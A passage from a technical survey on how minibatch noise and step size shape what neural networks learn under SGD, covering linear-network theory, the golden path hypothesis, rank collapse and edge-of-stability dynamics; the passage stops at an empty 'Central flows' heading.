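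In larger networks, noise does not always make neighbouring layers equal in size. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) shows that, without weight decay, SGD equalizes the layers' gradient noise by the end of training. For a two-layer network with label noise, p whitened inputs and k outputs, a formula in *SGD vs GD* (Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion, 2024) shows that noise stops changing the layers' relative size when the sum of squared weights in the first layer is p/k times that in the second. Noise therefore drives a balanced network with ten inputs and one output away from balance. The linear theory assumes balance, which noise restores only when there are as many outputs as inputs.

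This process is also slow. Corlouer and colleagues trained networks with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, starting from unbalanced weights. They found that the imbalance shrank relative to the size of the weights, but mainly because the weights grew, while the absolute imbalance changed little.

### Sparser solutions in diagonal networks

The imbalance affects which function the network learns when several fit the data. If the only training example has inputs 2 and 1 and target 2, a linear model with coefficients (1, 0) fits it, and so does one with (0.8, 0.4). Of all the pairs that fit, the first has the smallest sum of absolute values and uses only one input, while the second has the smallest sum of squares.

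*Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) studies diagonal linear networks, in which each coefficient is a product ab of its own two weights. Every coefficient starts at zero with an imbalance a² − b² = 4α², where α is the starting scale. Earlier work had shown that this imbalance determines which solution gradient flow finds. It finds the sparse solution with the smallest sum of absolute values when α is small (the rich regime), and the solution with the smallest sum of squares when α is large (the lazy regime).

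SGD shrinks each pair's imbalance by the factor 1 − η²g² at every step, just as in the one-unit network. Pesme and colleagues prove, for an SDE with a slightly simplified noise covariance, that the final solution is the one gradient flow would find from a smaller starting scale:

α_eff = α exp(−2η c ∫ loss dt)

where c is the average square of the input in question, and the integral covers the whole run. The noise is proportional to the remaining error, so it lasts only as long as the loss does. Slower convergence gives a sparser solution. No label noise is needed, but adding some keeps the integral growing and strengthens the effect, at the price of slower convergence or none at all.

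Their experiments used 40 examples with 100 inputs, of which only five mattered. At every starting scale they compared, SGD found solutions with lower error on new data than gradient descent did. To test the mechanism directly, they computed α_eff from the loss curve of an SGD run, started noiseless gradient descent from that scale, and reached nearly the same solution. This match is stronger evidence than the lower error alone, because it checks the predicted size of the effect. They expect the advantage to disappear for very large α.

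Diagonal networks are unusual among linear networks, however. Lyu and Zhu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Rank-1 Linear Neural Network*, point out that a fully connected linear network with one output, started from small weights, finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, not the sparse one. They propose a simplified model in which every hidden weight matrix has rank one, and show that it behaves like a fully connected network under gradient flow. In their model, noise makes the solution depend less on the starting weights, but this effect vanishes when there is only one layer. So noise seems to reduce the influence of the starting weights in fully connected networks too, while the preference for using few inputs belongs to the diagonal architecture.

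### Losing rank under label noise

In a fully connected network, the counterpart of a sparse solution is a low-rank one. Varre and colleagues compare gradient flow with label-noise SGD in two-layer linear networks. The smallest case needs only one more hidden unit than the example above. With two hidden units, a and b are lists of two weights each, the output is (a·b)x, and the updates keep their form:

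a → a + ηgb, b → b + ηga

The vectors a and b span a parallelogram whose area is multiplied by 1 − η²g² at each step. Gradient flow keeps this area constant, so vectors that start out pointing in different directions never become exactly parallel. Label noise shrinks the area to zero at the same rate as it removed the imbalance, so the vectors end up parallel and the two hidden units act as a single unit.

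For any number of inputs and outputs, Varre and colleagues track the corresponding volume, the determinant of a matrix built from all the weights. They prove that gradient flow conserves this determinant and that label noise makes it decay exponentially, whatever the starting weights. The proof requires only that the loss depends on the product of the two weight matrices, so it also covers networks that apply an activation after the product, but not networks with an activation between the layers.

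The theorem guarantees only that at least one direction collapses, which is enough to make a volume zero but is weaker than the phrase "low rank" suggests. If the hidden layer is narrower than the inputs and outputs combined, the determinant is zero from the start and the theorem is uninformative. To explain why more directions should disappear, Varre and colleagues derive an equation for the singular values of the first layer in the case of one output, though they do not fully solve it. In this equation, the noise pushes the singular values apart and pulls the smaller ones toward zero.

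Without label noise, minibatch noise has the same effect only while the loss is above zero. As in diagonal networks, the total effect depends on the integral of the loss over training, so a network that fits its data quickly may keep most of its volume.

### One-way jumps

In the results so far, noise moves the weights gradually. *Implicit bias of SGD in $L_2$-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) describes sudden jumps in networks with three or more layers and weight decay. Such networks have local minima of different ranks. The task is matrix completion, filling in a matrix from some of its entries, and each SGD step uses one known entry chosen at random.

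Wang and Jacot prove that, for sufficiently small learning rates and weight decay, SGD started from any weights has a positive probability of reaching the neighbourhood of a lower-rank minimum and, once there, zero probability of returning to a higher rank. The proof of the downward jump relies on an unlikely sequence of draws. If SGD draws entries from only a few columns for long enough, only weight decay acts on the other columns, and they shrink almost to zero. The trap described in the section on depth then prevents a return, because weight decay overpowers the noise as well as the gradient along a very small mode. Noise of constant strength would allow jumps in both directions, so they reject it as a model of SGD.

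Wang and Jacot's experiments use a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, ?) and (0.25, 1). Setting the missing entry to 4 gives rank one, but gradient descent almost always ends at a rank-two solution with a small number in that position. A three-layer network trained by SGD with strong weight decay and a large learning rate jumped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. The network recovered the missing entry when they lowered both settings after the jump, but not when they lowered them before it. When they replaced 0.25 with 0.1, none of five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did.

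The main weakness is the waiting time, which "can easily be absurdly large" according to the paper. The columns take on the order of 1/(λη) steps to decay, where λ is the strength of weight decay. In the first experiment that is 50 steps. One column holds two of the three known entries, and the chance of drawing from it 50 times in a row is about one in 600 million. The jump came much sooner than such a run would be expected, so it probably did not happen the way the proof describes. The proof also assumes that SGD draws examples independently, but training usually goes through a shuffled dataset and uses each example once per pass, which rules out long runs from one column. Because the jumps only lower the rank, training for long enough would also reduce it below what the data require.

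### When noise selects a solution

These results seem to contradict Corlouer and colleagues, who found that noise changes little besides timing, but the settings differ. In their setting, with unlimited fresh data and whitened inputs, only one linear map minimizes the loss, and noise cannot change which one. Noise can still rearrange the weights that produce that map, but this doesn't affect the strengths of the modes, which are what Corlouer and colleagues tracked. The other results involve either several maps that fit the data or many sets of weights that produce the same map.

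| Result | Data | What keeps the noise going | What the noise changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corlouer and colleagues | unlimited fresh examples | remaining error, or label noise | timing of the modes |
| Pesme and colleagues | fewer examples than inputs | remaining error | which solution fits the data |
| Varre and colleagues | fixed dataset | label noise | number of hidden directions in use |
| Wang and Jacot | matrix with missing entries | weight decay, which prevents an exact fit | rank of the learned map |

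They also differ in speed. In the one-unit network, learning a mode takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, while removing an imbalance through label noise takes a number proportional to B/(η²σ²). With η = 0.01, σ² = 0.1 and B = 100, the weak mode in the worked example is half learned after 345 steps, but the imbalance takes about ten million steps to fall by a factor of e. A short run can therefore look like gradient flow even if noise would eventually transform the weights. Corlouer and colleagues connect their finding to the golden path hypothesis, that noise has no lasting effect when every batch is new.

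### Does SGD converge at all?

All of these analyses either assume that the weights stay bounded or prove it only in special cases. Proving it for a deep linear network is hard because the gradient is a polynomial of degree 2L − 1 in the weights, while standard convergence proofs require a gradient that grows no faster than the weights do. With a polynomial gradient, a step that is too long can move the weights to a point where the gradient is much larger, which makes the next step even longer.

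Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, give what they describe as the first proof that SGD converges with probability one in deep linear networks. The proof does not require whitened data. Under its conditions, the loss converges, the gradient goes to zero, and the weights approach the set of critical points.

The conditions are still restrictive. The loss must include the penalty λ(½‖θ‖²)^β, where β is at least the number of layers L. If β = L, λ must also be large enough. As the weights grow, this penalty grows much faster than ordinary weight decay (β = 1), and it pulls large weights back more strongly than the rest of the loss can push them out. The learning rate must start below a certain bound and shrink slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of its squares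 is finite. For example, it can be proportional to 1/k at step k.

In the paper's experiments, the weights also stayed bounded when the learning rate shrank as k^(−0.4), too slowly for the theorem to apply. These experiments used networks of three and four layers and 300 examples with 70 inputs. Convergence remains unproved without a penalty, the setting of most results in the linear theory.

The theorem does not identify the critical point that SGD approaches, and bad minima are possible because the networks have a penalty and may have three or more layers. It also requires Σ η² to be finite, which limits the effect of noise. In the one-unit network without a penalty, noise multiplies the imbalance by roughly exp(−(σ²/B) Σ η²) over the whole run, so some of the original imbalance remains however long training lasts.

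## Whether minibatch noise matters in practical networks

In linear networks, minibatch noise mainly changes the timing of learning when every batch is new, but it can change the solution when training repeats a fixed dataset. The same distinction matters for nonlinear networks. Language models mostly train on fresh text, while image classifiers often train on the same images hundreds of times.

### Fresh data and the golden path

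Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, proposed the golden path hypothesis, under which SGD on fresh data follows the path of noiseless gradient descent with fluctuations added. The batch size would then affect the speed and stability of training but not its path. The alternative is a fork in the road, where noisy and noiseless training learn different functions.

They trained an image classifier (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million synthetic pictures, and the language model GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters, on web text. A third network, ConvNeXt-T, made ten passes over randomly altered ImageNet photographs, which only approximates training on fresh data. When they trained on small fixed subsets, large batches lowered the loss faster at first but levelled off at a higher loss than small ones. On fresh data, large batches kept the loss lower throughout,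 compared at the same number of steps. For the same number of examples, small batches did better on CIFAR-5m because they allowed more steps.

Lower loss with large batches is compatible with either hypothesis, so Vyas and colleagues also changed the noise level partway through training. They trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 sequences for 2,880 steps, 60% of the run, and then switched to batches of 512. The loss fell sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used 512 throughout, shifted to a later time. On CIFAR-5m, the curves matched without a shift. In the reverse experiment, adding noise raised the loss at once, and the loss then followed the curve of a run with the higher noise level.

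Two networks with the same loss can make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues measured the distance between networks' predictions as half the sum of the absolute differences between their output probabilities, averaged over test examples. This distance is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. On CIFAR-5m, they raised the batch size from 32 to 512 after 1,500 of 12,000 steps. The distance between this network and a low-noise network with the same loss soon nearly matched the distance between two low-noise networks with different random seeds. A network trained with small batches throughout stayed further from the low-noise network. They found the same result with the language model and with CIFAR-5m runs that all started from the same weights.

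Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis fails on repeated data and in constructed examples where noise helps SGD escape a sharp minimum. They acknowledge that it also fails for individual weights, partly because the hidden units of two networks can be in different orders. They prove it only for a quadratic loss with constant noise, where the average weights of many SGD runs equal those of gradient descent at every step. The proof requires the gradient to be linear in the weights. Even in a two-layer linear network the gradient is not linear in the weights, so noise adds a drift.

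The evidence for the hypothesis is therefore experimental, and it is good for the noise levels tested. These did not include zero, because the low-noise runs still used batches of 512, which have 8 or 16 times less noise than the other runs. The shift in the language model's curve also means that noise had slowed its progress somewhat, much as noise delays modes in linear networks.

### Full-batch training on a fixed dataset

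When training reuses the same data, the most direct test is to remove the minibatch noise and see whether the network still generalizes. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) did this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs, by computing the gradient on the whole set at each step. They kept random crops and flips of the images at first, and added the following changes one at a time.

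| Training | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, otherwise the same | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, adjusted learning rate | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Limit on the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty, doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

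Most of the gap came from taking too few steps and from unstable training steps. The gradient penalty closed most of the rest. To compute it, the squared length of the gradient on each fixed block of images is averaged over the blocks and multiplied by η/4. Earlier theory had shown that SGD with small but finite steps behaves, on average, as if this term were part of the loss. The average squared length equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance between blocks, so the penalty discourages weights where the gradient differs greatly from block to block.

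The one-unit linear network ŷ = abx shows how such a penalty, which is deterministic, can reproduce the slow effect of noise. Let the inputs be ±1, the blocks single examples, and σ² the variance of the label noise. Once ab = s, the average squared gradient is σ²(a² + b²), so the penalty is (η/4)σ²(a² + b²). Gradient flow on this term shrinks the imbalance a² − b² at the rate ησ², exactly the rate at which label noise shrinks it under SGD.

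Geiping and colleagues then removed the remaining randomness. Without any altered images, the full-batch method reached 89.17%, compared with 90.07% for SGD with newly tuned settings. With ten altered copies of each image, fixed in advance, the full-batch method reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD. Adding simple random noise to the original full-batch run did not bring it up to SGD's accuracy. One kind of noise raised accuracy to 79.25%, and another lowered it to 61.41%.

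So good generalization doesn't require minibatch noise, at least on this dataset. But the full-batch run without a penalty, which is the closest counterpart of linear theory, finished about two points below SGD. To match SGD, Geiping and colleagues had to add the average effect of the noise to the loss as a penalty.

### Hidden units that collapse

Noise may also simplify a network, leaving it with fewer active or distinct units than its architecture provides. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) describes weight configurations that SGD cannot leave, whichever batches it draws. If a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, and φ(0) = 0, their gradient is zero on every example. Units with identical weights also stay identical. Near such a configuration, the noise that pushes the weights away is proportional to their distance from it.

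Noise proportional to a weight's size can shrink the weight toward zero even when the average gradient would make it grow. Suppose each step multiplies a small weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average weight over many runs grows by 5% per step. But one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.9, so in a typical run it shrinks toward zero.

In a two-layer linear network with label noise, a mode of strength s collapses in this way if

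s < ησ²/(2B)

The collapse threshold equals the amount by which label noise lowers the final strength of a stronger mode. Chen and colleagues proved a matching condition for a single unit with a smooth activation, which gives the same threshold for tanh. With η = 0.1, σ² = 0.1 and B = 1, only modes weaker than 0.005 collapse, and with B = 128 the threshold is 0.00004. Collapse can improve generalization because the weakest modes of a dataset often consist mostly of noise. If the learning rate drops later, some collapsed modes can grow again, but they take longer because they start closer to zero.

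Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, with GELU activations. After training, many units in the same layer had nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Larger learning rates and fresh random errors in the labels both left fewer distinct units. At a high learning rate, accuracy levelled off after 10,000 steps. But training at that rate for up to 30,000 more steps further reduced the number of distinct units and led to higher accuracy once the rate was lowered.

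The label-error experiment is the best evidence for the mechanism because it changes the noise directly. The other results are harder to interpret. The theory depends on η/B, but changing the batch size had no simple effect. All the networks also used weight decay, which can shrink unused weights without any noise. *The Janus effects of SGD vs GD* (Xu, Galanti and colleagues, 2023) proves that in regularized linear regression, the weights along directions absent from the data vanish under both SGD and gradient descent, though faster under SGD.

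The mechanism needs only noise that is strong compared with the signal, so it could operate on fresh data and without unstable steps. Weak components would stay suppressed while the batches were small and start growing when the batches became larger. This would fit the language model's delayed curve, although nobody has shown that collapse caused the delay.

### Large steps that keep the noise alive

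On a fixed dataset without fresh label noise, minibatch noise fades as the network fits the examples. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) argue that large learning rates keep the noise from fading. The weights jump back and forth across a valley of the loss, which can happen even without noise, and the loss levels off above zero. Since the variance of SGD's noise is proportional to the loss, the noise persists and acts roughly like label noise of constant strength.

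In diagonal linear networks, such noise shrinks the coefficients that are not needed to fit the data. For other networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that the noise shrinks the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. A ReLU unit contributes nothing to this gradient on examples where it is off, so the noise would favour units that respond to few examples.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the conjecture without weight decay. In a DenseNet, a deep image classifier, they measured the share of units in a late layer that were active and distinct on a typical image. This share was usually 50–60% after training with small steps and 10–20% with large ones. Test error also fell, from 60% to 35% in their basic setup on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 kinds of object. Training for longer with large steps gave sparser features and lower error, but they say it is still unclear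 whether the sparsity causes the improvement.

It is also unclear how much of the effect in deep networks comes from noise. The experiments on diagonal linear networks tested noise and large steps separately. Full-batch gradient descent with large steps generally did not find the sparsest solution, and neither did SGD with small steps. The DenseNet experiments varied only the step size and its schedule, so they support an effect of noise combined with large steps, but not of noise alone.

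### A theorem about effective width

*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, by Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), proves a form of simplification for two-layer ReLU networks on nearly arbitrary fixed datasets. As the width goes to infinity, the incoming weights and biases of all the units end up along at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can divide the training inputs into an active and an inactive side.

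The limit is finite because a ReLU unit is linear as long as the same examples activate it. Call its outgoing weight a, and combine its incoming weights and bias into one vector u. With the rest of the network held fixed, the unit's share of the regularized loss is

a(v·u) + (λ/2)(a² + ‖u‖²)

where λ is the strength of weight decay and v depends on the active examples and their errors. For a given set of active examples and sign of a, this expression has only one best direction for u. There are finitely many sets of active examples, so there are finitely many directions.

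For the four examples of exclusive-or, P is 14 and the limit is 27 directions. For 100 examples with ten inputs each, the limit is usually in the tens of trillions, so a network of practical size could satisfy the theorem without any two units sharing a direction.

The theorem is also weak evidence about minibatch noise, because that noise averages out as the width grows and the steps shrink. The algorithm separately adds independent Gaussian noise of equal strength to all the weights, and the limiting equation contains only the full gradient, weight decay and this added noise. Liang and colleagues then let the added noise go to zero after training has converged. Their result requires a fixed dataset and weight decay, but not label noise or large steps.

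### Forgetting the starting weights

In a linear network, noise gradually erases the imbalance between layers, which removes some of the influence of the starting weights. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this influence also fades in ordinary networks. They trained ResNet-9 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with starting weights at 25 scales, the largest 25 times the smallest, and measured the remaining influence by the spread in average test accuracy across these scales.

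With plain SGD, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, test accuracy ranged from about 85% for the smallest starting weights to below 60% for the largest, although all the networks fitted at least 99.5% of the training examples. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes made almost no difference.

For SGD, Das and colleagues propose measuring training time by (1/B) Σ η², summed over steps, instead of by passes through the data. The same quantity controls how fast noise removes imbalance in the one-unit linear network. The values below are calculated from their formula, ignoring the gradual decay of the learning rate.

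| Batch size | Learning rate | Passes | (1/B) Σ η² | Spread in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

The spread falls sharply once this quantity exceeds about 1. The match is impressive for a formula derived from a two-weight network, but it doesn't show that the mechanism is the same. The networks use batch normalization, so multiplying a normalized layer's weights by 25 leaves its output unchanged but makes each step's relative effect on the weights 625 times smaller. Large starting weights therefore act like a tiny learning rate, which could explain the poor accuracy without imbalance. Smaller batches also meant more steps, because the number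 of passes through the data was fixed.

Other parts of training can also erase the influence of the starting weights, often faster than minibatch noise does. At a learning rate of 0.01, adding strong weight decay cut the spread to 0.3 points at both batch sizes. Adam, at the original learning rate of 0.001 and without weight decay, had a spread of 4.3 points with batches of 128 and 1.6 with batches of 16. Under a standard SGD recipe with a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered images, the spread at batch size 128 rounded to 0.0 points. A theory without noise may therefore wrongly predict that the starting weights have a lasting influence, but adding weight decay to the theory could correct this as well as adding noise could.

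### Language models and the shape of the loss

*The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) examines how much the loss can rise when each weight moves by a small fixed amount, which the golden path tests did not measure. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Two settings, β₁ and β₂, determine how far back these averages reach, with values closer to 1 reaching further.

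Cattaneo and Shigida replace this memory with an approximately equivalent correction to each step. Without noise, the correction favours weights where the loss is less sensitive if

β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)

is positive, and more sensitive if it is negative. For the common values 0.9 and 0.999 it is 9 − 999 = −990. Noise adds a term that works in the opposite direction and also depends on β₂. With β₁ = 0.9, a longer memory for the squares should therefore lower the sensitivity in small batches and raise it in large ones. The predicted changeover is at a batch size of about twice the noise scale, which is the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the full gradient.

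As predicted, the effect of β₂ reversed between small and large batches in a 280-million-parameter language model with the Llama 3 design, trained on about 25 billion tokens of text without repeating a batch. In a smaller model that made many passes over a short text, the best β₂ for performance on new text also depended on batch size as predicted. The theory keeps only the leading effects of noise, so it predicts the direction of these changes but not their size.

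Noise can therefore affect where training ends up even on fresh data. The golden path hypothesis could still hold, because it concerns losses and predictions after the noise has dropped to the same level, whereas Cattaneo and Shigida compared the sensitivity of models whose batch sizes had differed throughout training. They suggest that this sensitivity may matter later, when developers fine-tune a model or store its weights at lower precision, but they did not test this. Both language models in these fresh-data experiments are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

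### When noise can be left out

For a nonlinear network, dropping minibatch noise is a safe simplification under these conditions:

- The data are fresh, or training stops before repetition matters. In the experiments of Vyas and colleagues, runs on fixed datasets followed the fresh-data runs for most of training before levelling off.
- The prediction concerns the loss or the learned function, and the comparison is with a network whose noise is low by the end. Predictions about individual weights, the number of distinct units or the sensitivity of the loss need separate evidence.
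- Exact timing is unimportant, and the components being learned are neither so close in strength that noise could change their order nor so weak that it could suppress them. In the linear model, the second requirement means that s is well above ησ²/(2B).

If the prediction depends on balance between layers, the run must also be short enough that noise barely changes that balance. In the one-unit linear network, this requires (σ²/B) Σ η² to be much smaller than 1.

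Gradient flow on the plain loss is not a reliable model of SGD for long training on a fixed dataset. Adding the gradient penalty to the loss captures part of the noise's average effect while keeping the model deterministic.

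## The size of the learning rate

Even without minibatch noise, gradient descent differs from gradient flow because its steps have a finite length. When the learning rate η is small, this mostly affects timing. In the worked example with modes of strength 3 and 1, gradient descent at η = 0.1 has half learned the two modes by times 1.48 and 3.57, respectively, compared with 1.33 and 3.45 under gradient flow. But above a certain learning rate, gradient descent can't settle at the solution that gradient flow finds.

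### The stability limit

Take a single weight x with the quadratic loss ½Sx², where S is the curvature. The derivative is Sx, so one step gives

x → x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

With S = 10 and η = 0.15, each step multiplies x by −0.5. The weight jumps across the minimum but lands closer to it. At η = 0.25 the factor is −1.5, so every jump lands further away. The steps converge only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires

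S < 2/η

Gradient flow has no such limit, because it follows x₀e^(−St) and converges for any positive S.

With many weights, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the matrix of second derivatives. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, therefore has to stay below 2/η. In a one-layer linear model with whitened inputs, the sharpness is 1 everywhere, and any learning rate below 2 works. In a deep linear network, the sharpness depends on the weights and differs between solutions that compute the same function.

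For the one-unit network with loss ½(s − ab)², the second derivatives at a minimum form the matrix with rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its eigenvalues are zero along the valley of solutions and a² + b² across it. If the imbalance a² − b² equals c, the sharpness is

a² + b² = √(c² + 4s²)

Let s = 3 and let the imbalance c = 8. Gradient flow conserves c and ends at a = 3, b = 1, where the sharpness is 10. Gradient descent can't settle there if the learning rate η is above 0.2. At η = 0.25, it can settle only where the sharpness is at most 8, so the imbalance has to fall to 5.3 or less. Even a balanced minimum has sharpness 6, so no minimum is stable above η = 1/3.

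The table follows gradient descent at η = 0.25, starting close to the unstable minimum.

| Step | ab | Loss | Imbalance c | Sharpness of the minimum with that c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.90 | 0.005 | 8.00 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 2.49 | 0.13 | 7.90 | 9.9 |
| 8 | 1.08 | 1.84 | 6.17 | 8.6 |
| 12 | 2.48 | 0.14 | 3.34 | 6.9 |
| 30 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.24 | 6.8 |

The loss rises more than three-hundredfold, then falls to zero. Each step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²(s − ab)², the same factor by which label noise shrinks it. In this case, jumps across the valley keep s − ab away from zero until the imbalance is small enough for the jumps to die out. Lewkowycz and colleagues named this kind of escape to a flatter region a catapult in 2020. Training ends at the same function gradient flow would have found, but with very different weights.

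In a chain of L balanced layers, each weight is s^(1/L), and the derivative of the product with respect to any one weight is s^(1−1/L). The sharpness is the sum of the squares of these derivatives, which gives the limit

η < 2 / (L s^(2−2/L))

For s = 3, the largest stable learning rate is 0.33 with two layers, 0.096 with four and 0.028 with ten. Balanced weights give the flattest minimum, so an unbalanced chain requires even smaller steps.

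### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

These limits matter in practice because networks tend to move into sharper regions as they train. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness of many networks during full-batch training and found that it tends to keep rising while it is below 2/η, which they call progressive sharpening. In a VGG image classifier that followed gradient flow, sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. To keep sharpness below 2/η throughout, gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and more than 16,000 steps. Yet the same network trained successfully in 329 steps at η = 0.16, where the limit is only 12.5.

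At the limit, training enters a regime called the edge of stability. The weights begin to oscillate along the sharpest direction and the loss sometimes rises, but training doesn't diverge. The sharpness hovers at or just above 2/η, and the loss still falls in the long run. Cutting the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run made the sharpness immediately start rising again, until it reached the new limit. The same behaviour appeared with tanh, ReLU and other activations, in a transformer, and in a deep linear network. With momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, the sharpness levels off at a different value, which is 3.8/η for standard momentum of 0.9.

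Many of these networks followed gradient flow closely until their sharpness reached 2/η, and then departed from it. The deep linear network and the transformer did not follow it closely even before that point, so removing the activations doesn't guarantee that gradient flow is a good approximation.

Progressive sharpening also has exceptions. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the sharpness typically drops at the end of training. It rises less on easy tasks and in shallow networks, and hardly at all in very wide networks in the lazy regime.

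### What linear networks explain

A deep linear network sharpens because the derivative of its output with respect to one layer contains the other layers as factors, so the curvature grows with the weights. In the one-unit network with s = 3 and small balanced weights, the sharpness first drops from 3 to 1.5 and then rises to 6. In a ten-layer chain, it rises from nearly zero to 72.

Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, extend this to arbitrary inputs, in linear networks with one unit per hidden layer. Their main quantity is the dataset difficulty Q, the squared length of the shortest list of coefficients that fits the data in ordinary linear regression. For two balanced layers, they prove that the sharpness at a solution lies between

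λ√Q + m₁/√Q and λ√Q + m/√Q

Here λ is the average squared input along the direction where that average is largest, m is the average squared target, and m₁ is the part of m that comes from that direction.

Suppose two uncorrelated inputs, x₁ and x₂, have average squares 1 and 0.01. For the target y = x₁, Q is 1 and the sharpness is 2. For y = x₁ + 5x₂, Q is 26 and the sharpness is about 5.3. In the second target, x₂ contributes only a fifth of the average square, but fitting it takes a large coefficient. A network started from small weights learns x₁ first, so its sharpness keeps rising while it fits the x₂ term.

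In image data, Q increases with the number of training examples, which agrees with the observation that larger datasets produce more sharpening. Yoo and colleagues also report that Q predicts the degree of sharpening in larger fully connected networks with activation functions. The linear result therefore carries over as a predictor, although its bounds apply only to the linear model.

With two random examples, their two-layer model also reproduced the edge of stability, including the loss spikes and gradually shrinking oscillations that they saw in a transformer. In the one-unit network, the sharpness instead crossed the limit once and ended well below it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that the sharpness often ends further from 2/η in matrix factorization and two-layer networks than in deep networks.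 The sharpness hovers at the limit only if something keeps pushing it back up. Nothing does this in the one-unit network once it has fitted its only target, while a model with a second, slower direction still has that direction left to fit.

Proofs about large steps exist mainly for special architectures. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) proves that gradient descent and SGD converge in diagonal linear networks for finite learning rates below a certain bound. It also identifies the solution for any learning rate at which training converges to a perfect fit. As in the earlier analysis of noise, this is approximately the solution that gradient flow would reach from smaller starting weights. The size of this reduction varies between inputs and usually grows with the learning rate.

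Whether this helps depends on which inputs it affects. In full-batch training, the first gradients are largest for the inputs that matter, so the starting scale shrinks most for those inputs. In effect, this adds an extra penalty on the coefficients the network should learn. In the earlier example with inputs 2 and 1 and target 2, the sparse solution (1, 0) has a higher total penalty than (0, 2) if the penalty on the first coefficient is more than twice the penalty on the second. SGD avoids this distortion because the gradients of single examples are spread more evenly over the inputs. In an experiment with 20 examples and 30 inputs, three of them relevant, larger steps improved SGD's solutions and worsened those of full-batch gradient descent. For the edge of stability, Even and colleagues give only a heuristic extension of the argument.

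No one has yet explained why nonlinear networks sharpen as much as they do. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that sharpening occurs only if the level at which the sharpness would stabilize is above its initial value and the effective learning rate leaves room for it to rise, but these conditions don't explain why it occurs. The effect of width is also unsettled. Cohen and colleagues found less sharpening in wider networks, but the experiments of Yoo and colleagues suggest that this may not hold for the squared loss.

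### Self-stabilization

It is easier to explain why training survives at the edge. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, show that the oscillations themselves reduce the sharpness. Suppose the weights are displaced by a distance x along the sharpest direction u. Expanding the gradient around the undisplaced point gives

gradient of the loss + xSu + ½x²(gradient of S)

The second term makes the weights jump back and forth. The third does not change sign with x, so every step also moves the weights a little toward lower sharpness. Write y for S − 2/η, the amount by which the sharpness exceeds the limit. Then, approximately,

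x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(α − ½βx²)

where α is the rate at which gradient flow would raise the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the sharpness gradient. When y is positive, the oscillation grows until ½βx² exceeds α. The sharpness then falls below the limit, the oscillation shrinks, and progressive sharpening starts the cycle again.

In the one-unit network, the third term lowers the imbalance by 2ηcx² per step near the limit, which matches the exact factor used above. α is zero on the valley of solutions, so nothing raises the sharpness again and there is no second cycle.

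The equations also suggest why Yoo and colleagues' model depends on numerical precision. When they used more precise arithmetic, the drop began at a different sharpness, and the loss could blow up. A smaller rounding error leaves a smaller x at the start of the cycle, so the sharpness can climb further before the oscillation is large enough to stop it.

Damian and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, gradient descent stays close to a path that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. They assume that progressive sharpening occurs and that only one eigenvalue has reached the limit. The network can be nonlinear, but the loss has to be smooth, and the kinks in ReLU prevent that.

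### Central flows

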